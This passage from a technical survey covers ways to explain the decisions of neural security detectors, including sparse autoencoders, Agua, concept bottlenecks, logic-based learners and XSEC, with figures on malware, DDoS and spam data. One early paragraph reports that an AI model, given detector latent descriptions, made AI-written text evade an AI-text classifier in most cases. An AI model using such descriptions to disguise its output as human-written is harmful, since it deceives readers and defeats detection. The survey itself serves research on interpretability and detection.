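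| Description of the latent | Points to | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headers | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "See" as a pointer to another place | Human | 42,744 | 755 |
| Closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | Human | 45,779 | 30 |

An auditor using TCAV would probably not have thought to test for double colons. It is debatable whether they are a shortcut. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting quirk can be fair evidence if AI-written text contains it consistently across contexts, and they leave that judgment to the auditor. However, a writer could remove such a quirk in seconds.

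Two further tests checked the descriptions. In the first, Gemini rewrote documents to remove one described property at a time. If the descriptions are right, removing a property should change the output more when its latent is more important. The rank correlation between a latent's importance and the size of the change was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 for the more varied documents. Rewriting also shifted latents it was not meant to touch, which makes the result harder to interpret.

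In the second test, Gemini tried to make AI-written documents pass as human. It changed at most 8.7% of the verdicts when simply asked to do so, but 60–100% when given the list of active latents and their descriptions, updated over three rounds. The descriptions evidently cover much of what the classifiers rely on, and they would be just as useful to someone trying to evade detection.

### Detectors that receive a table of properties

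Many malware detectors receive a fixed list of properties, such as an EMBER record, and have no tokens to highlight. XNNTab, which Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, introduced, adapts SAEs to this kind of data. It takes four steps:

1. Train an ordinary neural network on the table.
2. Train an SAE on the activations just before the network's last layer.
3. Retrain the last layer to make its predictions from the rebuilt activations.
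4. Merge the decoder with the last layer. Both are linear, so if W is the last layer's weights, the merged weights are W′ = W D.

Each latent then adds its activation, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the score of each class. A separate algorithm names each latent by searching for a simple rule that describes the table rows that activate it most strongly.

Elhadri and colleagues tested XNNTab on seven datasets, none of which contains malware or network intrusions. The closest is Spambase, which describes 4,601 e-mails mostly by how often certain words and characters occur. XNNTab achieved an F1 of 0.948, compared with 0.945 for the original type of network, 0.921 for logistic regression and 0.957 for XGBoost, a set of decision trees. At least on this data, using an SAE did not reduce F1.

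For the spam model, Elhadri and colleagues list rules for five latents. One rule requires few occurrences of "hp", some exclamation marks and some dollar signs. The punctuation is plausible evidence of spam. The word "hp" is probably a shortcut, because researchers at Hewlett-Packard compiled the dataset and their legitimate mail would often contain it. An analyst can spot this at once, which is a good argument for the method.

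The rules describe the latents poorly, though. Each covers only 31–56% of the e-mails that strongly activate its latent, and weaker activations can contradict the rule altogether. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, explains a prediction that a 48-year-old has a high income. One active latent, whose rule is "age at most 24 and at most 31 working hours a week", adds 1.38 to the score for a low income. A reader would conclude from this explanation that the model had mistaken the person's age.

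On malware data, the rules might be accurate but unreadable, such as "hash bin 417 of an EMBER record is above zero." Many latents can also be active at once. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types with 54 input features, the average prediction involved 115 latents. XNNTab also retrains the last layer, so it explains a modified detector rather than the analyst's original.

### Are the detector's own units enough?

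SAEs take time to train and can introduce errors of their own. They would be unnecessary if people could understand a network's units directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that people mostly can, and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. On this account, design problems in Inception v1 made its last layers look incoherent, and with ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata makes a similar argument for language models but calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

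*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of this for language models. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a unit and what it contributes to the model's output. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the unit adds the word "John" to the output in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

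Two other studies of language models reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the units describe the computation as sparsely as SAEs do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that units are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely. The benefit for detection is moderate so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected units without any training and used them to recognise harmful text. These generally did better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

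These results weaken the argument that SAEs are necessary, but they may not apply to small security models. The pseudonymous *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) measured how many units each of 23 language models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of units rose about twentyfold. If the trend extends to detectors, which are often smaller than any of these models, a detector would use a larger share of its units for each input but fewer in total.

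Individual units take little effort to inspect, and Coull and Gardner could interpret some of them in a raw-byte malware detector. For a detector with a few hundred units in its last layers, an analyst can reasonably start with those and train an SAE only if they can't be interpreted. To compare the two approaches fairly, a researcher would describe units and SAE latents from the same detector in the same way, set each to zero, and check which descriptions better predict how the verdict changes.

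## Can a second model translate a detector's decisions into named concepts?

Researchers name SAE latents and single units after finding them. Another option is to choose the concept names first and train a second model to translate the detector's activations into them. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this for neural networks that manage computer networks. It needs very little human labelling because a language model proposes the concepts and describes the training examples in words. The paper tests the system on three neural networks, including a security classifier that detects denial-of-service attacks.

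The idea comes from *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes a prototype for Gelato, a neural network that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. The prototype reproduced 98% of Gelato's choices, compared with 94% for Trustee, an earlier tool that trains a decision tree to copy a network. Trustee's full tree had 195 decision nodes, and even a single path through a pruned version was hard to interpret. Patel and colleagues wanted to replace such paths with concepts like "rapidly depleting buffer".

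### How Agua works

Training takes five steps:

1. **Propose concepts.** A language model summarises a survey paper on the field. For each possible output of the network, it then lists concepts that could lead to that output. A human operator edits the list and removes concepts that overlap.
2. **Describe inputs.** The language model receives the values of one input, a short explanation of each value, and the list of concepts. It describes the input by filling in the blanks of a fixed template.
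3. **Link the two.** A text-embedding model turns each description and each concept into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Agua calculates the cosine similarity between them and sorts it into low (up to 0.2), medium (0.2 to 0.6) or high.
4. **Train the concept mapping, δ.** This small network receives the explained network's activation and learns to predict the similarity level of every concept.
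5. **Train the output mapping, Ω.** This single linear layer receives only the output of δ and learns to reproduce the explained network's output.

With g(x) for the activation, as before, the surrogate is

f′(x) = Ω(δ(g(x))) = W δ(g(x)) + b

where W holds the weights and b the offsets. (Patel and colleagues write h(x) for the activation.) δ doesn't receive the raw input, and Ω receives neither the input nor the activation. The explained network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Training Ω also includes a penalty that favours explanations with few concepts.

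Agua uses the language model only in training. To explain a new input, it passes the input's activation through δ and multiplies each concept's result by that concept's weight in Ω. Repeating the calculation for a different output shows what would have favoured that output.

Agua needs a fixed-length activation, so it can't explain detectors made of decision trees. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a second model that provides concept explanations for any black-box classifier.

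### invoice.exe through Agua

Patel and colleagues did not apply Agua to malware, but invoice.exe can show how it would work. This invented version has three concepts and, for simplicity, one score for each instead of three similarity levels:

| Concept | Score from δ | Weight in Ω | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Packing | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary installer | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.2 |

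The contributions add up to 2.4, and an offset of 1.1 brings the total to 3.5. This corresponds to a probability of 0.97, the same as the detector's score. An analyst would see "code injection" as the main reason.

δ takes an activation from inside the detector as input, and Ω is trained to predict the detector's output. The concept names come from outside the detector, as do the labels used to train δ to recognize concepts such as code injection.

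Agua's display can mislead because it rescales the contributions so that they are all positive and add up to the output probability. "Ordinary installer" would have a positive share of about 0.09, even though it lowered the malware score.

### Detecting denial-of-service attacks

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a target with traffic until legitimate users can't reach it. LUCID, a neural network from 2020, uses low-level statistics about a flow to label it as benign or part of an attack. Patel and colleagues trained Agua on 1,000 flows from the public dataset CIC-DDoS2019 and tested it on another 450.

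The final list of ten concepts needed little editing and included "typical application behavior", "high request rates", "protocol anomalies", "payload anomalies" and "geographic irregularities". According to Agua, LUCID recognised benign flows mainly by typical application behaviour and the absence of payload anomalies.

In a SYN flood, the attacker sends many requests to open a connection but never completes the handshake. The main concepts for this attack were payload anomalies and protocol anomalies. "Protocol anomalies" fits, but "payload anomalies" is harder to interpret because a request to open a connection normally carries no payload. The concept might represent missing data, or something else that happens to get a similar score. An analyst could not tell from either name that the handshakes were incomplete. Patel and colleagues added that detail from their own knowledge of the attack.

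Their main measure is fidelity, the share of test inputs for which the surrogate gives the same output as the original network. They summarise Agua's results as 93–99%. The detailed figures, with two different language models, are:

| Network explained | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned tree | Agua with Llama 3.3 | Agua with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato (video quality) | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.982 | 0.983 |
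| Aurora (data transmission rate) | 0.215 | 0.235 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| LUCID (DDoS detection) | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

The large gap is for Aurora, which is not a security model. For LUCID, Trustee's full tree and the best version of Agua differ by about four of the 450 flows. Agua also has an advantage in this comparison because it starts from activations that the network has already computed, whereas Trustee's tree works from the input features. The case for Agua in DDoS detection therefore depends on whether its concepts are more useful than a tree, which Patel and colleagues did not test with security analysts.

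### What language models propose

Research on image classifiers shows that language models can generate invalid or redundant concepts. *Language in a Bottle* (2022), which presents an early classifier built on such concepts, used 477 crowdworkers to identify invalid ones. Newer systems filter the lists automatically. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a language model generated an average of 26 concepts for each of 100 image categories, and filters reduced this to about 17 by removing long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too similar to the category's name.

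Such filters compare texts, so they don't show whether a classifier could detect the concept. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that language models had suggested "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts for photographs of skin lesions.

"Geographic irregularities" may be a similar mistake, since low-level flow statistics don't normally show where traffic comes from. Patel and colleagues require that concepts can be inferred from the network's inputs, but they leave the operator to enforce this. A language model given a survey could easily suggest "steals passwords" as a concept for a malware detector that receives only byte counts and section sizes.

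Labels from a model can be wrong too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from models that process images and text with labels from people. On bird photographs, the best model had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On simple computer-generated shapes, no model had a precision above 0.32, possibly because the shapes were unlike the models' training data. Network flows and EMBER records are also unlike ordinary text, so an analyst should check a sample of the labels by hand.

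Patel and colleagues ran such a check on 16 video-streaming inputs by filling in the template themselves and comparing the resulting concept scores with those from the language model. On average, more than 72% of the top five concepts matched. They did not repeat the check for network flows.

### Debugging, changing data and retraining

Patel and colleagues also used Agua to improve networks, but only the two that are not security classifiers. Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data, kept changing the speed sharply even when the connection was stable. Agua's explanation for the drops in speed was "rapidly increasing latency", meaning growing delays. They concluded that Aurora had too little information about latency, so they added average latency as an input, extended the history from 10 to 15 steps, and changed two training settings. The new version stayed close to the connection's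 full capacity.

The result is useful, but it doesn't confirm the explanation. Because they made several changes at once, the longer history or the new training settings might have solved the problem even if Aurora had never represented "rapidly increasing latency".

In the second case, Patel and colleagues used Agua to examine how network conditions had changed between Gelato's training data, from 2021, and recordings from June 2024. Average speeds had clearly changed, but that didn't show which conditions had become more common. They used Agua to label each recording with its three strongest concepts, and found that volatile throughput and rapidly depleting buffers had become more frequent, while extreme network degradation had become rarer.

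They then retrained Gelato only on recordings with concepts that had become more common. This version achieved a higher viewer quality score than one retrained on all the new data, which had still not caught up after more than 10 million training steps. In an earlier, simpler form of this approach, retraining the 2024 prototype on recordings with extreme network degradation improved results on slow connections, though performance fell slightly when the buffer was depleting rapidly.

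For retraining, the concepts only have to sort the data usefully, even if Gelato itself doesn't rely on them. The comparison was with retraining on all the data, so other ways of choosing a subset might also have worked. A security team could sort new attack traffic in the same way. DREAM, a system for Android malware, applies concepts to the related problem of drift.

### From attributions to malware tags

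The thesis *Deep Learning for Malware Captioning*, from the American University of Beirut, uses a second model to predict behavioural tags from feature attributions rather than activations. It calculates the attributions with integrated gradients, SHAP or LIME.

The data come from *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020), a public collection of nearly 20 million Windows files with EMBER features and behavioural tags. *Automatic Malware Description via Attribute Tagging and Similarity Embedding* (Ducau, Rudd and colleagues, 2019) had defined eleven tags: adware, crypto-miner, downloader, dropper, file-infector, flooder, installer, packed, ransomware, spyware and worm.

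Ducau and colleagues derived the tags from the names that ten antivirus vendors gave each file. They split the names into words, and malware analysts wrote rules linking words to tags. One file, which vendors called "Virlock" and "PolyRansom" among other names, received the tags ransomware, packed and file-infector. The method takes little effort, but the tags are noisy, and a missing tag doesn't mean the file lacks the behaviour.

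The thesis reports that integrated gradients worked best of the three attribution methods. With it, the second model predicted at least one correct tag for 97% of files, and its most confident tag was correct for 95%. The first measure is lenient because it counts a file even if the other predicted tags are wrong.

For invoice.exe, the second model would receive the attributions from the earlier table, including those for the high-entropy section and WriteProcessMemory. It might return "packed" and "dropper". It couldn't return "code injection", which isn't one of the eleven tags. The two routes differ as follows:

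| | Agua | Malware captioning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the names | A language model and an operator | A fixed list from malware researchers |
| Source of the training labels | Descriptions by a language model, compared using text embeddings | Antivirus names, translated by analysts' rules |
| What the second model receives from the detector | Activations | Attributions for input features |
| What it has to predict | The concepts, and from them the detector's output | The tags |

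The most important difference, shown in the bottom row, is that the captioning method doesn't require the tags to account for the detector's verdict. A tag could therefore be correct for the file without being the reason for the alert. Ducau and colleagues trained a network to predict the same tags directly from a file's features, without explaining any detector. It identified more than 95% of the tags with a false-positive rate of 1% per tag.

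Attributions may simply pass on information about the file's contents, because an integrated-gradients score depends partly on the feature's own value. A tag model could therefore recognise ransomware from those scores even if the detector had relied on something else. To test this, a researcher could train the same tag model on the raw features and on attributions from an untrained detector. If it did as well on these as on the original detector's attributions, its accuracy would provide no evidence about why the original detector made its decisions.

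### A sensible story the detector never used

A similar objection applies to Agua. A language model has learned what DDoS attacks usually look like, so it can produce a sensible explanation whether or not LUCID works that way. Patel and colleagues answer that the explanations come from the surrogate rather than the language model, and the surrogate has to reproduce the detector's output through the concepts. An occasional wrong description should matter little, because δ is trained on many examples. They say that consistent errors by the language model could corrupt the training data and lower fidelity.

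This is an advantage over asking a language model to explain an alert directly. Ω couldn't reproduce LUCID's decisions if the concept scores contained no information about them. But high fidelity doesn't show that the names are right, because a consistent error doesn't necessarily lower fidelity. If step 3 always swapped the scores for "payload anomalies" and "high request rates", δ would learn the swapped scores and Ω would swap the corresponding weights. Fidelity would stay the same, but the explanation would name the wrong concept.

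Correlated concepts can also make Ω's explanations misleading. If almost every program in the training data that injects code is also packed, Ω can give most of the weight to either concept with little effect on fidelity. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that when several routes lead to the same prediction, such an explanation may not reflect the original model's reasoning.

Experiments on image classifiers have shown this problem in practice. Debole and colleagues trained two classifiers on the computer-generated shapes, one with concept scores from an image-and-text model and the other with labels from people. Their F1 scores for the final answer were similar (0.96 and 0.99), but their scores for recognising the concepts were 0.31 and 0.99.

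De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in a bird classifier with random words, and the classifier still came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network. Its concept labels were tied to the bird species, so they revealed the correct answer. When the researchers removed this link, accuracy fell substantially with both real concepts and random words. Agua doesn't tie its labels to the output this way, so the problem may be less severe there.

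However, Agua's middle layer can also carry a lot of other information. Ω receives 30 numbers, one for each of three levels of ten concepts, while a single number would be enough to pass on LUCID's verdict. Patel and colleagues found that fidelity rose as they added concepts and then levelled off, which they interpret as better coverage of the network's reasons. But extra concepts would let more information through even if their names were meaningless. They compared the results only with always guessing the most common output, which is much easier to beat than a model that uses random phrases as its concepts.

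They also tested whether Agua's results are stable. When they asked the language model to describe the same input several times, more than 80% of the top five concepts recurred. When they added about 5% noise to the inputs, close to 90% of the top five concepts in the final explanations stayed the same. These figures are less impressive than they look, because five concepts chosen at random from LUCID's ten would match half of the top five on average.

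An analyst applying Agua to a malware detector could run the procedure twice, once with the proposed concepts and once with the same number of unrelated phrases. If fidelity is about the same in both runs, it isn't evidence that the concept names are right. If the proposed concepts give clearly higher fidelity, the analyst still has to check δ against programs whose behaviour is known, including packed programs that don't inject code and unpacked ones that do.

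## Can a detector be built to decide through concepts?

Agua's concepts belong to a second model, so they can only approximate the original detector's reasons. A developer who controls the design can avoid this approximation by making the detector compute its verdict from the concepts. Researchers have tried versions of this design on firmware, Windows programs and network traffic. In most of these versions, the concepts either have no names or are inputs to the model.

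### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One estimates a score between 0 and 1 for each named concept, and the other computes the verdict from those scores alone:

f(x) = h(c(x))

The list of concept scores, c(x), takes the place of the unlabelled activation g(x). Training requires the correct verdict y for each file and a correct value cₖ* for each concept. A common approach is to minimise both kinds of error together:

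error(h(c(x)), y) + λ Σ error(cₖ(x), cₖ*)

where λ sets how much the concept errors count.

Suppose a bottleneck detector gives invoice.exe the same three scores and weights as in the Agua example. If an analyst establishes that the program can't inject code and sets the code-injection score to 0, the total falls from 3.5 to 1.7 and the malware probability from 0.97 to 0.85. This correction changes the output of the detector itself, whereas in Agua it would change only the surrogate's output.

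The design guarantees that the score affects the verdict, but not that the score measures only the concept it is named after. Suppose two programs both inject code, so the correct score is 1 for each, but the network gives 0.95 to the unsigned program and 0.75 to the signed one. An analyst would read both scores as "present", but h can use the difference to infer which program is signed. The explanation then attributes the signature's effect to code injection. Researchers call this concept leakage. Training both parts together makes leakage more likely because the extra information reduces the error in the verdict. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference in this example, but would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

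The other difficulty is that someone has to label every training file for every concept. A tool like capa could do this automatically. But if capa can also label every new file, the developer can give its labels directly to a classifier, and the network doesn't need to estimate them.

### Self-explaining networks

A self-explaining neural network learns its own concepts, so it doesn't need concept labels. It also learns how relevant each concept is to a particular input. The score for one class is

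f(x) = Σ θₖ(x) · cₖ(x)

where cₖ(x) is the value of concept k and θₖ(x) is its relevance. Each product is that concept's contribution to the score. With fixed relevances, this would be a bottleneck with a linear final layer. Letting them vary makes the model more flexible. For example, code injection could count heavily in an unsigned program and hardly at all in a debugger.

This flexibility can also make the explanation uninformative. If every concept always has the value 1, the network that produces the relevances can compute the verdict by itself. One safeguard is a training penalty on abrupt changes in the relevances between similar inputs.

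In *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) tested this design on firmware for internet-connected devices. Their dataset has 38,887 files in ELF, the format Linux uses for programs: 38,073 benign files, 711 malware files and 103 "hackware" files (security tools that antivirus products may flag). They converted the first 1,024 bytes of each file into a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image, with each byte setting the brightness of one pixel. A small convolutional network then computed eight concepts, along with eight relevances for each of the three classes.

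The detector reached an accuracy of 99.38% on unaltered files. Always answering "benign" would have reached 97.9%.

Georgiades and colleagues then altered the images to cause errors, changing each byte value by at most 4 on the scale from 0 to 255. FGSM does this in one step along the gradient, while PGD and MI-FGSM take ten smaller steps. The researchers used cosine similarity to measure how far the concepts, relevances and contributions moved. They ran the same attacks on an ordinary convolutional network of almost equal size:

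| Attack | Accuracy, self-explaining | Accuracy, ordinary | Similarity of concepts | Similarity of relevances | Similarity of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10.4% | 64.8% | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.973 |
| PGD | 3.1% | 46.0% | 0.978 | 0.992 | 0.957 |
| MI-FGSM | 3.1% | 44.4% | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.953 |

Most verdicts became wrong, yet the explanations hardly changed direction. Georgiades and colleagues conclude that the concepts are stable and that the vulnerability lies in how the model combines them. But a high cosine similarity is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Suppose a detector labels a file as malware if its concept contributions add up to more than zero. Contributions of 5.0 and −4.9 total 0.1, so the file is labeled malware. If they change to 4.9 and −5.0, the total is −0.1 and the file is labeled benign. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions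 is still 0.9998, so an analyst would see nearly the same explanation for opposite verdicts.

The ordinary network's internal features were just as stable, with similarities of about 0.99. It also kept far more of its accuracy. The self-explaining design offered no protection here and may have made the detector more fragile. Georgiades and colleagues switched off the penalty on abrupt changes in relevance, so a version trained with the penalty might do better.

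They suggest using stability as a warning sign, by flagging files whose verdict changes while the concepts stay the same. This requires comparing the file with an unaltered version, which an analyst usually doesn't have. An earlier version of the same firmware might work, but they did not test this.

The model's verdicts did depend on the concepts. When the researchers deleted the concept that contributed most to each verdict, accuracy fell from 99.38% to 7.92%, compared with 98.29% when they deleted the one that contributed least. But nobody has said what any of the eight concepts means, and the researchers acknowledge that byte images are hard to interpret by eye. Knowing that "concept 3" decided a case is therefore of little use to an analyst.

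The results come from one dataset and one training run. The altered images also need not correspond to firmware that still works.

### Learning logical descriptions

Logic-based concept learning, which researchers have tried on the EMBER data, builds its rules from terms that experts already understand.

The terms come from an ontology, a formal vocabulary for describing Windows files. It covers properties of files and their sections, as well as 139 types of action, such as creating a file, which are inferred from the functions a file imports. *Knowledge-Based Dataset for Training PE Malware Detection Models* defines "high entropy" as more than 7.0 bits per byte and "low number of imports" as fewer than ten. Both cut-offs are defaults in pestudio, a tool analysts use for a first look at a file. On the EMBER data, the entropy cut-off separated malware from benign files fairly well, but many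 files of both kinds had fewer than ten imports.

Most of these learning algorithms start from a description that fits every file and gradually make it more specific, checking each candidate against the examples. One rule that Švec and colleagues obtained covers files with at least two sections that each have high entropy and a nonstandard name. This is typical of packed malware, which keeps its encrypted code in separate sections. The rule wouldn't match invoice.exe, which has only one section with entropy above 7.0.

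Homola, Anthony and colleagues (2025), in *A Note on Methods for Explainable Malware Analysis*, give a longer rule. It covers programs that meet three conditions:

- They have several executable sections, or an unusual number of the "MZ" markers with which Windows programs begin.
- They have at least one writable section.
- They perform at most one action from a list that includes accepting a network connection and listing threads.

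The first two conditions describe ways of hiding or unpacking code. It is harder to see why performing fewer of the listed actions should make a program suspicious. The rule is completely faithful because it is the detector, but an analyst may not understand why it works.

Early accuracy was low. In *Experimental Evaluation of Description Logic Concept Learning Algorithms for Static Malware Detection*, Švec, Balogh and Homola (2021) reached 56–67% accuracy on a balanced test set, where guessing would score 50%. In later work by Švec and colleagues, eight configurations averaged 62–72% accuracy on five sets of 1,000 files. The most cautious configuration flagged 3% of benign files but found only 29% of the malware. Another found 77% of the malware but flagged 40% of benign files.

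Computing time is part of the problem. For 1,000 files, the parallel algorithms used 24 hours of processor time, or about two hours on twelve threads. Švec and colleagues consider it infeasible to process the full EMBER dataset on consumer hardware. They also left out properties that mean little to an expert, such as byte counts, although these are known to improve detection considerably.

Demovič and colleagues compared six learners in 2025, four of which use simpler logics that are faster to search. Each had two hours. One dataset mixed 5,000 malware files of many kinds with 5,000 benign files. The other contained 5,000 files from the WannaCry ransomware family and 15,000 benign files:

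| Learner | Accuracy, mixed malware | False positives, mixed malware | Accuracy, WannaCry | False positives, WannaCry | WannaCry files found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCEL | 72% | 31% | 94% | 0% | 76% |
| CELOE | 71% | 42% | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| ELTL | 67% | 58% | 83% | 21% | 97% |
| DELTL | 63% | 18% | 80% | 0% | 24% |
| SPELL | 69% | 23% | 87% | 1% | 53% |
| ALC-SAT | 68% | 35% | 86% | 2% | 53% |

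SPELL and ALC-SAT progressed much faster than the others, but this did not solve the accuracy problem. Descriptions of a single family worked better, probably because its members share a structure that malware in general lacks. Even so, the WannaCry figures are less impressive than they look, because labelling every file benign would give 75% accuracy on that dataset.

CELOE's rule for WannaCry was short and easy to understand, but its two conditions, that the program can create files and contains file paths, also describe a lot of ordinary software. OCEL's rule added a condition on process handling and a limit on eight other actions, and it produced almost no false alarms. This accuracy made the rule harder to read, because, as Demovič and colleagues note, people find limits of this kind hard to interpret.

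Homola and colleagues report that joining rules for five families with "or" gave an F1 of 91% and a false-positive rate of 0.24%. A detector like this would probably miss families it had not been trained on.

### Logic Explained Networks

Logic Explained Networks (LENs) combine the same kind of vocabulary with a neural network, which can learn from far more files. In *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks*, Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024) applied them to all 800,000 labelled EMBER files. Each input is a predicate, a statement that is true or false of a file, such as "has a section with high entropy".

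Training identifies the predicates that matter most to the network. To explain one verdict, the LEN joins the relevant predicates with "and", adding "not" where a predicate is false. One explanation was "has a high-entropy section, is not a library, and has no debug information". A security expert found this plausible because it points to packed malware. Joining many of these explanations with "or" gives a rule for the whole malware class.

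These rules can become very long, so Anthony and colleagues developed a method to shorten them. The method drops explanations whose precision is below a threshold, then raises and lowers the threshold as long as the accuracy of the combined rule improves.

The network's accuracy depends on how many predicates it receives:

| Predicates | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.1% | 24.5% |
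| 50 | 91.3% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 92.3% | 6.5% |
| All | 87.0% | 11.8% |

Anthony and colleagues cite another paper's results for an ordinary deep network, which had 95% accuracy and 4.8% false positives. On a smaller sample, their LEN reached 87%, compared with at most 72% for the description-logic learners. That comparison is probably unfair to the learners, because the LEN had 5,000 files for training and testing, while Švec and colleagues had used five separate sets of 1,000.

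The readable rules do not always match the network. *Logically Explainable Malware Detection* (Anthony, Giannini and colleagues, 2024), a workshop version of the study, reports how often the rule for the whole class agreed with the network. With 25 predicates, the unshortened rule agreed on 93% of files but had 42,175 terms. The improved shortening method cut this to at most 225 terms, but agreement fell to 84%, so the short rule gives a different verdict from the network on about one file in six. The best accuracy, 92.3%, came from a network with 1,000 predicates, for which the study reports no readable rule.

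It is also unclear how much the neural network adds. Homola and colleagues report that an ordinary decision tree with 200 predicates reached 91.6% accuracy, with 9.1% false positives, so much of the accuracy seems to come from the predicates.

The "concepts" in both logical methods are therefore readable input features. Experts define them, and a script calculates them from the file before any learning. Because they don't come from a model's activations, these methods can't show whether a neural detector has learned "code injection" by itself. The explanations also can't include any behaviour missing from the vocabulary.

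### Prototypes instead of concepts

XSEC, introduced by Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, also computes its verdict and explanation together, but it does without concepts. It learns several prototypes, or typical patterns, for each class. Each prototype j has a mask mⱼ, a list of zeros and ones that selects a few input features. XSEC turns the selected features into a vector and calculates how close that vector is to the prototype:

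sⱼ = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance between the two, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The final layer receives only these similarity scores. XSEC explains a verdict by adding up the masks of the predicted class's best-matching prototypes, weighted by similarity. If one mask selects features A and B with a similarity of 3, and another selects B and C with a similarity of 1, the importance scores are 3 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C.

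The analyst therefore gets a ranked list of input features, much as with LIME or SHAP. The list is quicker to produce. Explaining the PDF test set took 3.4 seconds, compared with 194 for LIME. The list also doesn't vary between runs of the same trained model, but Shreekumar and colleagues did not test whether retraining would produce the same prototypes.

They compared XSEC with ordinary networks on five datasets of 10,000 to 20,000 examples each:

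| Task | Accuracy, XSEC | Accuracy, ordinary | False positives, XSEC | False positives, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDFs | 98.95% | 99.85% | 0.70% | 0.10% |
| Phishing websites | 93.85% | 96.10% | 7.10% | 3.80% |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.42% | 1.10% | 0.95% |
| Windows malware families | 94.79% | 95.72% | 1.32% | 1.09% |
| Types of network attack | 99.92% | 99.92% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

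XSEC lost little accuracy, as Shreekumar and colleagues say, but it raised seven times as many false alarms on PDFs and almost twice as many on websites. These results use ten prototypes per class. With twenty, XSEC raised no false alarms on PDFs and its false alarm rate on websites fell to 5.6%, but its explanations became less faithful, especially for network traffic. Developers may have to choose between fewer false alarms and more faithful explanations.

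In the network intrusion data, the minimum "time to live", which limits how far a packet can travel, is 31 for most benign flows and often higher, such as 254, for malicious ones. In a case study, XSEC ranked this feature among the top three for one correctly classified flow of each kind. It also ranked the feature highly when it mistook a benign flow with a value of 254 for an attack. The value reflects network paths and computer settings, so it is probably a shortcut, and the feature's name alone is enough to alert an analyst to it.

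### When to replace a detector

The figures come from different data, so they show what each design achieved rather than which one is best:

| Design | Data | Accuracy | False positives | Expert work beyond labelling the classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining network | Firmware, 98% benign | 99.4% | Not reported | Naming the concepts after training |
| Description-logic rules | EMBER, 1,000 files per set | 62–72% | 3–40% | A shared vocabulary |
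| Logic Explained Network | EMBER, 800,000 files | 92.3% | 6.5% | A shared vocabulary |
| XSEC | Five security datasets | 93.9–99.9% | 0.03–7.1% | None |

A concept bottleneck would require the most labelling, and Shreekumar and colleagues give the labelling work as a reason for avoiding concepts. Building a vocabulary also takes expert effort, but a script can then apply it to any number of files.

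False alarms are likely to matter most for a detector that checks every file. Švec and colleagues cite a large case study that found about 80 benign files for every malicious one. Given 1,000 malicious and 80,000 benign files, the best LEN would catch about 910 malicious files and raise about 5,200 false alarms. The ordinary network that Anthony and colleagues list would catch 940 and raise about 3,800 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce both detections and false alarms, so a fair test would set the two detectors to the same false-positive rate and compare how much malware each finds.

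A team that trains its own detector on readable properties and can tolerate some loss of accuracy could realistically replace it with one that decides through concepts. The team would do well to start with a task that comes after the first alert, such as sorting detected malware into families, where a mistake does less harm than blocking a legitimate program. A precise rule for one family, like OCEL's for WannaCry, could also run alongside the existing detector and explain the alerts that the rule itself raises.

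Building a detector that decides through concepts is much less realistic when its inputs are raw bytes, which have no readable names. The new model's concepts would also explain only its own verdicts, so a team that needs to know why its current detector flagged invoice.exe would still have to examine that detector.

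## How can we tell whether a concept is faithful to the model's computation?

An analyst who has labeled a direction in a trained detector's activations "code injection" must establish several separate claims before treating that label as the detector's reason for an alert. Many studies test only one of these claims and call the result "faithfulness", so scores from different papers may not measure the same thing.

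### Five claims

| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
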